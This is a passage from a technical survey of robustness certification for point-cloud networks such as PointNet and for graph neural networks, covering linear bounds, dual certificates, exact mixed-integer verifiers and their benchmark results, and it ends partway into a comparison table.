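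3DCertify bounded the coordinates of 300,000 rotated points in 0.1 seconds. This measurement excludes the network, so it does not show that 3DCertify can verify a network on clouds of that size as quickly.

### Certified shares and run times

Lorenz and colleagues verified PointNet models without alignment networks. The pointwise layers have 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 features, and layers of 512 and 256 neurons follow the maximum. Xiao and colleagues later used 3DCertify's networks to compare that verifier with MaxLin. Both groups drew 100 objects from ModelNet40 and calculated the share of correctly classified objects that they could certify. The table shows their results for rotations of up to ±3° without splitting, and for perturbations that move every coordinate independently by up to 0.005.

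| Points | Rotation, 3DCertify | Coordinates, 3DCertify | Coordinates, MaxLin | Time per cloud (coordinates), 3DCertify | Time per cloud (coordinates), MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 18 s | 11 s |
| 32 | 94.0% | 58.5% | 64.6% | 35 s | 18 s |
| 64 | 93.5% | 40.7% | 47.7% | 96 s | 37 s |
| 128 | 81.1% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 207 s | 86 s |
| 256 | 66.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 495 s | 200 s |

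A 3° rotation can move a point by 0.05, ten times the coordinate budget, but it is much easier to certify because it has only one free parameter. With 1,024 points, 3DCertify still certified 37.1% of objects for the same rotations, compared with 28.1% using DeepPoly's constant bound.

MaxLin took less than half as long as 3DCertify on the larger clouds, but its advantage in the share of clouds certified is modest. It certified three more clouds than 3DCertify at 128 points, and each tool certified only four at 256 points. These figures, from 2021 and 2024, are for networks with ordinary training, which is not designed to make verification easier.

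Training made a much larger difference than the choice of relaxation. Lorenz and colleagues trained some networks to classify correctly even under the worst case that interval bounds allow. With 64 points and a coordinate budget of 0.01, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, but the verifier certified none of its predictions. The interval-trained network was 77.6% accurate, and the verifier certified 91.4% of its correct predictions, for a certified accuracy of about 71%. With 2,048 points, interval training gave 77.4% accuracy, and the verifier certified 94.9% of the correct predictions, for a certified accuracy of about 73%. A large number of points therefore does not by itself prevent certification, if a loss of about eight percentage points in accuracy is acceptable.

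Using average pooling instead of max pooling also makes networks easier to verify. Among networks that Lorenz and colleagues trained on adversarially perturbed clouds of 256 points, the certified share was 43.7% with average pooling and 3.2% with max pooling, again at a budget of 0.01. The network with average pooling was about five percentage points less accurate.

### Alignment networks and l2 budgets

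All PointNet results for 3DCertify and MaxLin concern either transformations or coordinatewise budgets. A coordinatewise certificate still implies an l2 certificate with the same small radius, per point or in total, because no coordinate changes by more than the distance its point moves.

3DVerifier computes l2 radii directly, as well as l1 and coordinatewise radii. Mu and colleagues report an average l2 radius of 0.0471 for a five-layer PointNet with average pooling on 1,024 points. This radius limits the combined movement of all points, so one point can move by 0.0471 or every point by about 0.0015. Attacks needed average displacements of 0.39 and 0.46, roughly eight to ten times the certified radius, and the true robustness radius may lie anywhere in between. The search for the largest certified radius took up to ten steps per cloud, at 22 seconds per step.

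3DVerifier also handles an alignment network, which 3DCertify could not. The difficulty is that the matrix depends on the same coordinates that it multiplies, so both factors of each product can change. Let $p$ lie between $l_1$ and $u_1$, and $q$ between $l_2$ and $u_2$. The products $(p-l_1)(q-l_2)$ and $(p-l_1)(u_2-q)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives linear bounds on $pq$:

$$l_2\,p + l_1\,q - l_1 l_2 \;\le\; pq \;\le\; u_2\,p + l_1\,q - l_1 u_2.$$

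If $p$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $q$ between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the bounds at $p=q=1$ are 0.95 and 1.05.

3DVerifier works forward at this layer, because substituting backward through such a product would mean tracing both factors to the input again for every later neuron. It bounds each product once between two linear functions of the input and stores them. For later layers, it substitutes backward as far as the product, then replaces the product with the stored functions. With an l2 budget, it took an average of 128 seconds on a nine-layer network with max pooling and 1,024 points.

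The "full" PointNet in these experiments is smaller than the original by Qi and colleagues. It has one alignment network instead of two, and its 13-layer version has about 645,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the original.

Its radii are surprisingly large, and they vary widely. For nine layers and 1,024 points, the smallest l2 radius is 0.006, the average l2 radius is 0.959, and the average coordinatewise radius is 0.374. Suppose the clouds have the usual radius of 1, and the points of a table can be paired with those of a desk so that no coordinate differs by more than 0.748. The cloud halfway between them is then within 0.374 of both. If both predictions had this certified radius, the halfway cloud would need two different labels, which is impossible. A few very large values may explain the high average, but so may the unsound bound for max pooling, and the alignment network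 contains a max-pooling layer too. Until someone recomputes these radii with a sound bound, they are weak evidence that the full PointNet is robust.

### Why these methods have stayed with small PointNets

Run time is only part of the reason. The time per cloud in the table above grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, but memory can run out sooner. On a machine with 512 GB of memory, Mu and colleagues could not finish running 3DCertify on their set of 100 clouds for a nine-layer network with 512 points. For networks with ordinary training, however, precision is the tighter limit, since the certified share was already close to zero at 256 points, where the computation still took only minutes.

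In more recent work on general verifiers, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) recovers some of the lost precision by deriving the ReLU relaxation from the l2 ball itself. Ordinary bound propagation relaxes the ReLU neurons over a box around the ball, which includes inputs that the attacker cannot reach. For the function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the smallest value is $-\sqrt{2}$ on the disc of radius 1 but −2 on the square around it. With $n$ inputs, the gain can reach a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. A point cloud has thousands of coordinates, so l2 certificates for PointNet might benefit considerably, although the maximum over points would still need its own relaxation.

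*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) extends bound propagation to l0 budgets. Once the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin, it can find the worst case by adding up the largest reductions that the budget allows. If changing each of three inputs could lower the bound by 5, 3 and 1, an attacker who may change two of them can lower it by 8. This would be harder to apply to PointNet, because any point might be the one that the attacker moves across the space. The verifier would have to assume a wide range of features at every point, so its upper bound on the maximum over points would be very loose.

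For DGCNN, a verifier would also have to cover every neighbour list that could arise. Lorenz and colleagues left such networks to future verifiers. Certificates based on sampling or voting avoid this problem by treating the network as a black box. Gaussian smoothing, the usual alternative for larger networks, is one such method. Zhou and colleagues instead obtain l2 certificates from a vote over 32 parts of a cloud, each with 128 points. Both methods certify a new classifier built from many runs of the network, whereas layer-by-layer bounds apply to the network itself.

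## Bounding graph convolutional networks under attribute and edge changes

Linear bounds also work for graph convolutional networks, where the attacker flips binary attributes or changes edges instead of moving points. Changing edges alters the matrix $\hat{A}$ that multiplies the features in every layer. Attribute flips are easier to handle because they leave $\hat{A}$ fixed.

### Sorting the flips in a linear layer

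Take a GCN with one layer and no ReLU. Let $w$ be the weight vector of the predicted class minus that of another class. Leaving out the bias, the margin at the target node $t$ is

$$m = \sum_n \hat{A}_{tn} \sum_d X_{nd}\, w_d.$$

Each flip changes $m$ by an amount that does not depend on the other flips. The harm of flipping attribute $d$ of node $n$ is

$$\Delta_{nd} = \hat{A}_{tn}\max(w_d,0) \;\text{ if } X_{nd}=1, \qquad \Delta_{nd} = \hat{A}_{tn}\max(-w_d,0) \;\text{ if } X_{nd}=0.$$

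Keeping the $q$ most harmful flips at each node, then taking the $Q$ most harmful of those, gives the exact worst case under a local budget $q$ and a global budget $Q$.

In the earlier example of three nodes in a row, let node 1 be the target. A single layer gives weight 0.5 to node 1 and 0.41 to node 2, and does not use node 3. Let $w=(3,1,-2)$, and let the attributes be $(1,1,0)$ at node 1 and $(1,0,0)$ at node 2. The margin is $0.5\cdot 4+0.41\cdot 3 \approx 3.22$.

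| Flip | Harm |
|---|---|
| Node 1, attribute 1, from 1 to 0 | 1.50 |
| Node 2, attribute 1, from 1 to 0 | 1.22 |
| Node 1, attribute 3, from 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| Node 2, attribute 3, from 0 to 1 | 0.82 |
| Node 1, attribute 2, from 1 to 0 | 0.50 |
| Node 2, attribute 2, from 0 to 1 | 0 |

With $Q=2$, the attacker can lower the margin by at most 2.72, leaving 0.50, so the prediction is robust. With $Q=3$, the margin falls to −0.50, and the three flips are an actual attack. Two of these flips are at node 1, so a local budget of $q=1$ rules this attack out. With that local budget, the prediction is robust for every $Q$.

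### Relaxing the ReLUs and the attributes

With a hidden ReLU layer, the effects of flips no longer simply add up. Zügner and Günnemann first cut the graph down to the nodes that can influence the target, then replace the exact problem by a linear programme, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. They do so in three steps:

1. For each hidden neuron, they compute the smallest and largest possible input, $R$ and $S$. The first layer is linear up to the ReLU, so sorting the flips gives the exact values. Deeper layers use interval arithmetic.
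2. If $R<0<S$, they let the neuron's output take any value in the triangle bounded by $0$, its input $y$ and the line $S(y-R)/(S-R)$. Other neurons are always off or always linear and need no relaxation.
3. They let each attribute take any value between 0 and 1, and limit the sums of the changes instead of the number of flips.

Every real attack satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the minimum is a lower bound on the true worst-case margin.

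Zügner and Günnemann also state a theorem that the third step does not loosen the bound, because the linear programme always has an optimal solution with binary attributes. A counterexample is an isolated node with one attribute, $x=0$, whose margin is the sum of two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$. The margin is 0.5 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the prediction is robust, but the linear programme cannot certify it because the margin is 0 at $x=0.5$. The certificate is still sound, because allowing fractional attributes cannot raise the minimum.

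### The dual bound

A general solver would be slow on so many variables, so Zügner and Günnemann use the dual problem, a maximisation in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Any feasible solution with a positive value is therefore enough for a certificate, even if it is not optimal.

The dual bound has a simple interpretation. It bounds each ReLU with $R<0<S$ by the same two lines as for PointNet, except that the slope $\omega$ of the lower line can be any number between 0 and 1. Use the lower line where the neuron's output raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces it. Substituting these lines gives a linear lower bound $\ell(X')$ on the margin at any changed attributes $X'$, whose coefficients determine a harm $\Delta_{nd}$ for each flip, as in the linear layer. The certified margin is

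$$g = \ell(X) - \Big[Q\rho + q\sum_n \eta_n + \sum_{n,d}\max(\Delta_{nd}-\eta_n-\rho,\,0)\Big].$$

The dual variables $\rho \ge 0$ and $\eta_n \ge 0$ weight each unit of the global budget and of node $n$'s local budget, respectively. The bracket is at least as large as the harm of any allowed attack, because each flip does at most $\rho+\eta_n$ harm plus its excess in the last sum, and an attack contains at most $Q$ flips in total and $q$ at each node.

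In the hand-worked example with $Q=2$ and no local limit, setting the dual variable $\rho$ to 1.22 gives a bracket of 2.72, the exact worst case. Setting it to 2 gives 4, which is also a valid bound but exceeds the margin of 3.22, so it is too large to certify robustness. Zügner and Günnemann derive the best dual variables in closed form. With these values, the bracket equals the sum that sorting would give.

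The slopes are the only remaining free parameters. Optimising them by gradient ascent closed the gap between the bound and an actual attack for most nodes. Setting every slope to $S/(S-R)$ is much faster and lowers the average certified budget by only 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

The same calculation suggests an attack. If the bound is not positive, one can make the flips that the sorting selected and run the original network. A changed prediction proves that the node is not robust. With ordinary training, the share of nodes that received neither a certificate nor a successful attack was at most 30% at every budget on each of the three datasets.

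### Training with the bound

Because the bound is differentiable, it can be part of the training loss. For each node, Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\sum_{y\ne y^*}\max(0,\,M-g_y),$$

where $g_y$ is the certified margin over class $y$. Once every certified margin reaches $M$, the penalty disappears, so the network gains nothing from becoming still more confident. For labelled nodes, $M=\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90% for the right class against one rival even in the worst case. Unlabelled nodes enter the penalty with their predicted class and a smaller target, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, since those predictions may be wrong.

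The experiments used GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, trained with labels for 10% of the nodes. The attacker could flip at most 1% of the attributes at each node, and robust training assumed a global budget of $Q=12$.

| Dataset | Training | Nodes certified at $Q=12$ | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 67% |
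| Citeseer | Robust | 76% | 18.5 | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust | 91% | 35.6 | 83% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 86% |
| PubMed | Robust | 63% | 47.6 | 86% |

The low figures for ordinary training mostly reflect real weakness rather than loose bounds. On Citeseer, attacks at $Q=12$ succeeded on two thirds of the nodes. Leaving the unlabelled nodes out of the penalty greatly reduced the share of nodes that robust training certified, to 54% on Citeseer and 74% on Cora-ML. Robust training lowered accuracy only slightly, except on the labelled nodes of PubMed, where accuracy fell from 99% to 90%.

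The certified shares include wrong predictions, so they are not certified accuracies. On Citeseer, the robust network classified about 71% of all nodes correctly but had certificates for 76%, so at least one node in twenty had a certificate for a wrong label.

On Cora-ML, for nearly every node with a certificate for 50 or more flips, the network assigned at least 80% of the nodes in its neighbourhood to the same class. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust, because each neighbour has a large influence when there are few, and the attacker has more attributes to flip when there are many.

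### Intervals and polyhedra

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) compares the dual bound with two other methods. The interval method is the fastest but loses the relations between neurons, as it does for PointNet. Chen and colleagues' method keeps these relations by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the attributes. The region between such bounds is a polyhedron. For a ReLU with $R<0<S$, the lower line has slope 1 if $S \ge |R|$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. The method then sorts the flips by harm, as before. For a GCN with one hidden layer, this is essentially the dual bound with every $\omega$ set to 0 or 1, so the results are close, as expected. The table shows the share of nodes that each method certified at $Q=10$ on networks with ordinary training.

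| Dataset | Interval | Dual | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Cora-ML | 13.7% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| PubMed | 2.2% | 12.9% | 13.6% |

The dual and polyhedra methods did not certify exactly the same nodes. Since both are sound, one can run both and accept a certificate from either.

The polyhedra method's practical advantage over the dual method is speed. On a graphics processor, it ran faster on Citeseer and Cora-ML. Its running time roughly tripled from Citeseer to the much larger PubMed, while the dual method's grew more than sixfold.

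The choice of bound in the robust training loss made little difference. With the same penalty on all nodes, the certified share on Cora-ML at $Q=12$ was 91.7% with the dual bound and 91.2% with polyhedra. These runs largely reproduced the 2019 results for Citeseer and Cora-ML, but on PubMed, training with the dual bound gave a certified share of 82%, compared with 63% in 2019, so the PubMed figure is less certain.

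### Edge changes in PageRank models

Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid much of the difficulty of edge changes by using a different architecture. Their network, π-PPNP, first computes class scores for each node from that node's attributes alone. It then averages the scores over the graph with the matrix

$$\Pi = (1-\alpha)(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1},$$

where $D$ contains the number of edges leaving each node. Row $t$ of $\Pi$ records how often a random walk visits each node if it follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. Let $r_v$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of another class at node $v$. The margin at the target is then

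$$m = \sum_v \Pi_{tv}\, r_v.$$

The edges affect only $\Pi$, not $r$, so the attacker's task is to steer the walk toward nodes with low $r_v$.

Suppose the target $t$ links to nodes $a$ and $b$, which link only to themselves. Let $r_t=3$, $r_a=-1$ and $r_b=1$, with $\alpha=0.85$. The walk spends 15% of its time at $t$ and divides the rest equally between $a$ and $b$, so the margin is 0.45. If the attacker deletes the link to $b$, the walk spends 85% of its time at $a$, and the margin falls to −0.40. With the same scores but $\alpha=0.5$, the margin after the deletion would still be positive, at 1. A lower $\alpha$ also made more predictions robust in Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%.

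When there are only local budgets, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the exact worst case. Let $x_v$ be the total of $r$ that a walk from $v$ collects before its first jump back, on average, so that

$$x = r + \alpha D^{-1}A x, \qquad m = (1-\alpha)\,x_t.$$

The algorithm solves this equation for the current graph. At each node, it compares the $x$ of every possible neighbour with the average over the current neighbours. Adding an edge to a node whose $x$ is below the average reduces the margin, as does deleting an edge to a node whose $x$ is above it. The algorithm selects the additions and deletions that reduce the margin most within each node's budget, solves the equation again, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

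In the example, $x_a=-6.67$ and $x_b=6.67$ average to 0, so the algorithm deletes the edge to $b$. The result is exact because the best choice of edges does not depend on where the walk starts. For the same reason, one run for each pair of classes covers every node in the graph. With 10,000 edges under the attacker's control, the computation took a few seconds.

Under a global budget, where the exact problem is NP-hard, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the margin with a linear programme. They give each edge that the attacker controls an auxiliary node that switches it on or off. A walk that reaches a switched-off edge returns to the node it came from and steps again. Let $z_i$ be the traffic through node $i$, including these returns, and let $\bar{z}_i$ be an upper limit on it. Each flip at node $i$ uses $z_i/\bar{z}_i$ of the global budget. If $\bar{z}_i$ is a valid limit,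 no flip uses more than 1 unit of the budget, so the relaxed attacker can make every set of flips the real one can, and usually more.

The recommended way to compute $\bar{z}_i$ does not guarantee a valid upper bound. It uses policy iteration to find the largest share of time the walk can spend at node $i$, but this share does not include the returns. If $k$ of the node's $d$ edges are off, the traffic is larger than the share by a factor of $1/(1-k/d)$. In the example with $\alpha=0.85$, suppose the attacker controls only the edge to $b$. The largest share for $t$ is 0.15, but its traffic after the deletion is 0.30, so a single deletion uses 2 units of budget. With a global budget of 1, the linear programme gives a margin of 0.025 and certifies the prediction, although the deletion actually lowers the margin to −0.40.

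This version of the certificate is therefore unsound as printed. Multiplying the limit by the largest possible value of the missing factor fixes the error, and a looser limit in the paper's appendix already includes that factor. The exact certificate for local budgets does not use these limits.

The certificate's main restriction is that it requires the edges to act only through PageRank, with no ReLU after the averaging. Besides π-PPNP, it covers label propagation, which spreads known labels over the graph, and models that average the attributes before applying a linear classifier. It does not cover an ordinary GCN with hidden layers.

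Robust training is simpler for edge changes than for attribute changes, because the visit frequencies in the worst-case graph directly give the gradient of the margin. Bojchevski and Günnemann trained against an attacker who could delete all but one of the edges at each node, except for a fixed set that kept the graph connected. The certified share rose by around 13% at this budget. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, also rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss.

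### The bilinear programme for GCNs

In a GCN, edges affect both the hidden features and the weights the next layer uses to combine them. If the three nodes in a row from the earlier example have a single attribute that is 1 at node 1 and 0 elsewhere, node 2 has the value 0.41 after one layer. The second layer passes this value to node 1 with a weight of 0.41, which contributes 0.17. Deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 raises both the value and the weight to 0.5, and the contribution to 0.25. Since both factors depend on the edges, the margin contains products of variables.

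In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann published a second certificate, which expresses this problem as a bilinear programme. Such a programme is linear in each of two groups of variables when the other is fixed, but not in both together. It is not convex in general, so local search can stop at a solution that is not the worst case. A sound certificate therefore needs a lower bound on the minimum. One standard way to get this bound is to replace each product of variables with linear inequalities, as for PointNet's alignment network.

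The method applies to graph convolutional networks themselves but, according to Schuchardt and colleagues, covers only edge deletions. Insertions are harder in one respect because, unlike deletions, they can bring distant nodes into the target's neighbourhood.

### Classifying whole graphs

*Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) certifies the label of an entire graph, such as a molecule, against both edge insertions and deletions. Schuchardt and colleagues describe the version for a network with one graph convolution, a ReLU, an average over all nodes and a linear classifier. The convolution divides each node's sum by the node's own degree $d_n$, instead of by $\sqrt{d_n d_j}$ as in the standard GCN. With this normalization, the degree can move outside the ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u/d_n)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)/d_n$,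 and each node's contribution to the margin depends only on its own row of the adjacency matrix.

The procedure bounds each ReLU by linear functions. For each node, it then finds the greatest harm from one flip, two flips and so on up to the local budget, using the node's new degree each time. Dynamic programming distributes the global budget over the nodes. Sorting single flips by harm is not enough, because a changed degree rescales the effect of every edge at the node. Suppose one flip at node 1 causes a harm of 3 and two cause 4, while one flip at node 2 causes a harm of 2 and two cause 6. With two flips in total, choosing the most harmful flip at each step gives 5, but making both flips at node 2 gives 6.

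Treating the rows separately ignores the symmetry of an undirected graph's adjacency matrix and allows attacks that are impossible in practice. Jin and colleagues recover some of the lost precision with a Lagrangian dual. To the margin they add the term

$$\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}(A'_{ij}-A'_{ji}),$$

which is zero for every undirected graph $A'$. The minimum over all matrices, including asymmetric ones, is then a valid lower bound for any multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$, and gradient ascent finds multipliers that make it tighter. Dynamic programming solves the row-by-row problem exactly, so the looseness comes from the linear bounds on the ReLUs and from any gap that the multipliers leave.

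The paper develops a second method based on convex envelopes, the largest convex functions that lie below the original ones. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, the certificates are for networks with one or two layers, and comparison with the paper's own attack showed that both the attack and the certificate are often tight.

### Different costs for insertions and deletions

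Schuchardt and colleagues extend these certificates to separate costs $c^+$ for insertions and $c^-$ for deletions by looking for the flips that cause the most harm for a given total cost. This is a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag, except that each node also has its own limit.

In the table of harms for the linear layer, suppose a deletion uses 2 units of budget and an insertion uses 1, with a total budget of 3 and no local limits. The best attack combines the deletion with harm 1.50 and the insertion with harm 1.00, for a total harm of 2.50. Dynamic programming finds this optimum by recording the greatest harm achievable for each possible amount of budget used.

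A faster method sorts the flips by harm per unit of budget and allows the last one to be fractional. It takes both insertions (1.00 and 0.82) and half of the deletion (0.75), for a total harm of 2.57. This slightly overestimates the harm an attack can do, so the certificate remains sound but can fail to certify some robust predictions.

Edit costs enter each method differently. In the dual bound for attributes, the cost of each flip multiplies the dual variables of the budget constraints. In policy iteration, choosing the edges at each node becomes a small knapsack problem. For graph classification, the tables of harm are indexed separately by the number of insertions and deletions. The bilinear certificate needs no new derivation because it allows only deletions, so changing the deletion cost only rescales the budget. For permutation-equivariant networks, the resulting guarantees also hold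 for graph edit distance, which ignores node numbering.

### Later developments

By 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues considered certificates from random flips the state of the art for both attribute and edge changes. These certificates apply to a smoothed classifier. Other researchers kept the original network and replaced the relaxations with solvers that search for the exact worst case.

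## Exact verification of message-passing networks

A relaxed bound can fail to certify a prediction that is robust. Exact verifiers are both sound and complete because they search until they either prove that no allowed change alters the prediction or find one that does. Their running time can grow exponentially with the number of edges the attacker controls, so they have only handled small networks.

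Most of them target message-passing networks of the GraphSAGE type, whose layers have the form

$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C h_v + W \cdot \mathrm{aggr}\{h_u : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\} + b\big).$$

$C$ and $W$ are trained weight matrices, $b$ is a bias, and the aggregation is a sum, a maximum or a mean. With a sum, each edge adds one message. Unlike in a GCN, adding or removing an edge does not change the weights on other edges.

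### Encoding the network, the graph and the budget

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables may only take whole values. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, write the worst-case margin of a sum-aggregated network in this form. For each edge that the attacker may change, a binary variable $A$ is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is not. The message along the edge is $m = Ah$, where $h$ is the sender's feature. This is a product of two variables, but if $h$ lies between $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, four linear inequalities can replace it:

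$$\underline{h}A \le m \le \overline{h}A, \qquad h-\overline{h}(1-A) \le m \le h-\underline{h}(1-A).$$

The first pair forces $m = 0$ when $A = 0$, and the second pair forces $m = h$ when $A = 1$. These inequalities are called big-M constraints, after the large constant that keeps them from restricting $m$ when they should not apply.

A ReLU with output $x$, whose input $y$ lies between $R<0$ and $S>0$, needs a binary variable $z$ of its own:

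$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge y, \qquad x \le y - R(1-z), \qquad x \le Sz.$$

These constraints give $x=y$ if $z=1$ and $x=0$ if $z=0$. The budgets are linear too, since each edge contributes $A$ to the flip count if it was originally absent and $1-A$ if it was present.

The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear programme whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is not positive, the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and bounds each branch in the same way. It can stop before finding the exact minimum, once every open branch has a positive bound or it finds an allowed graph with a negative margin.

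### One neuron with two uncertain neighbours

The constants $R$ and $S$ determine how much branching is needed. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and two possible neighbours, neither linked to it yet, which would send the messages 2 and 3. Its input is $y = 2A_1 + 3A_2 - 1$. The attacker can add at most one edge, and the margin is $2.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. Then $y$ can be −1, 1 or 2, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the prediction is robust.

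A verifier that ignores the budget when it computes the bounds gets $R=-1$ and $S=4$. When $z$ can take fractional values, the constraints allow any output up to the usual upper line, $S(y-R)/(S-R)$. At $y=2$ this is 2.4, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2 and the solver has to branch, even though the programme contains the budget. A verifier that uses the budget when it computes the bounds gets $S=2$. The largest output at $y=2$ is then exactly 2, and the first linear programme proves robustness. In a network with hundreds of such neurons, each unnecessary branching can double the remaining work.

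Hojny and colleagues use the graph's topology to compute tighter bounds. Let $c_u$ be the smallest contribution that node $u$ can make to a neuron's input. For the lower bound, their static tightening sums $c_u$ over the receiving node's original neighbours, then makes the edge changes that lower the sum most, up to that node's local budget. Deleting neighbour $u$ changes the sum by $-c_u$, and adding $u$ as a new neighbour changes it by $c_u$. The upper bound works the same way.

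Aggressive tightening repeats this calculation during the search, using the edges the solver has already fixed and the remaining budget. In the example, setting $A_2=1$ uses up the budget, so $y$ must be 2. Setting $A_2=0$ leaves $y$ between −1 and 1.

### SCIP-MPNN

Hojny and colleagues built both methods into the open-source solver SCIP, and later papers call the result SCIP-MPNN. They tested it on two datasets of small graphs, MUTAG (molecules, 18 nodes on average) and ENZYMES (proteins, 33 nodes on average), using networks with three message-passing layers of 16 features. The attacker could add and delete edges, with a global budget of 1% to 10% of the number of edges. The time limit was two hours per graph.

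Static tightening cut SCIP's average time from 606 to 231 seconds on ENZYMES and from 680 to 196 seconds on MUTAG, and allowed it to solve 266 more instances. Aggressive tightening was slightly slower overall, but it reduced the time for robust MUTAG graphs from 336 to 238 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi was faster than SCIP throughout. On MUTAG, static tightening slowed Gurobi from 35 to 60 seconds. Almost all of those graphs were not robust, and good bounds do little to help find an attack.

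The local budgets in these main experiments were narrow. A node with the highest degree in its graph could gain or lose two edges, a node with one edge fewer could gain or lose one, and no other node could gain or lose any. Each run tested only one rival class. This is enough for MUTAG, which has two classes, but ENZYMES has six, so a "robust" result there covers only one of five rival classes and is not yet a certificate.

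Rounding errors in the solver can also make an answer unreliable, even though the encoding is exact. Hojny and colleagues left out 291 of 1,880 MUTAG instances and 85 of 6,000 ENZYMES instances because solver runs gave contradictory results.

The node classification experiments on Cora and Citeseer allowed only deletions, so for a two-layer network the programme has to include only the nodes already within two steps of the target. With a global budget of ten deletions and a local budget of five, the solver finished every instance almost instantly.

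### GNNEV

GNNEV, the verifier in Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), works backward from the output layer. It computes bounds for all layers, then gives the Gurobi solver only the last layer, whose inputs may take any values within their bounds. If no such values change the prediction, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, GNNEV adds the constraints of the preceding layer and the solver continues. GNNEV reports an attack only if a solution remains after all layers have been added.

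For node classification, the last layer involves only the target and its neighbours, so finding a proof early avoids encoding the much larger outer neighbourhood. The gain was moderate. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average time fell from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds. Graph classification benefits less because the encoding includes every node from the start.

GNNEV was the first exact verifier for maximum and mean aggregation. For both, it also uses the attacker's budget to tighten the bounds. If three neighbours have features of at least 0, 2 and 3, and the attacker may delete one edge, the maximum cannot fall below 2. For a mean, GNNEV considers every way to split the budget between insertions and deletions, because both change the number of neighbours being averaged.

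With three layers, sum aggregation, deletions only and 300 seconds per task, GNNEV and SCIP-MPNN solved nearly all nodes of Cora and Citeseer, even with a budget of 50. Whole graphs were much harder. On ENZYMES, with a budget of two deletions, GNNEV solved 495 of 600 graphs and SCIP-MPNN solved 491. With a budget of five, GNNEV solved 152 and SCIP-MPNN solved 35.

GNNEV also supports edge insertions, but Liu and colleagues tested them only on a preselected list, with one possible new edge per node in the node datasets and three in the graph datasets. The resulting certificates do not cover the other possible insertions, which number more than seven million in Cora if edges are directed.

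The verifier also handles attributes that vary within a range. In a graph of Amazon users, some of them fraudulent, one attribute is username length. Changing it to another value between 1 and 10 could alter a mean-aggregated network's prediction for 29.1% of the tested nodes.

### RobLight

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, do without a general solver. Their program, RobLight, marks every edge as present, absent or undecided, and applies two quick tests:

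1. It runs the network on the graph in which every undecided edge keeps its original state. If the prediction has changed, this graph is an attack.
2. It computes interval bounds that hold however the undecided edges turn out. If the predicted class stays ahead of all others, no attack remains.

If neither test gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge, preferably one close to the target, and tries it both flipped and unflipped. Each flip uses one unit of budget. When the budget runs out, only one graph remains, and the first test gives the answer.

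In the example with two possible neighbours, simple intervals give $y \le 4$ and a margin of at least −1.8, which is inconclusive. RobLight then branches on the second edge. Adding it uses up the budget, and the margin on the resulting graph is 0.2. Leaving it out gives $y \le 1$ and a margin of at least 1.2. The margin is positive in both branches, so the prediction is robust.

RobLight gets much of its speed from reusing stored values for nodes that a flipped edge doesn't affect, which are all but those nearby. For sums and means, it also multiplies by the weight matrix before aggregating. This tightens the bounds because a neighbour's features are then either all present or all absent. On Cora with sum aggregation and a budget of ten, these and the other optimisations cut the average time from 5.1 to 0.002 seconds on instances that all versions could solve. Budget-aware bounds, which had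 greatly helped SCIP, made almost no difference to RobLight.

The paper reverses the comparison in the second test, an obvious slip. The printed bounds for mean aggregation contain a more serious error, because they omit the case in which every undecided edge is absent. If a node has one certain neighbour with value 1 and one undecided neighbour with value 0, the mean is 1 without the undecided edge, but the printed upper bound is 0.5. RobLight's results for mean aggregation are certificates only if the program includes the missing case.

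### How the three tools compare

Lu and colleagues ran all three tools on four-layer networks. For Cora, the attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and each tool had 300 seconds per instance. For the graph datasets, the attacker could insert or delete up to five edges in total, and the limit was 600 seconds. The table shows the share of instances each tool solved, by finding either a proof or an attack. A dash means Lu and colleagues did not run the tool on that task.

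| Dataset | Aggregation | Rival classes tested | RobLight | GNNEV | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
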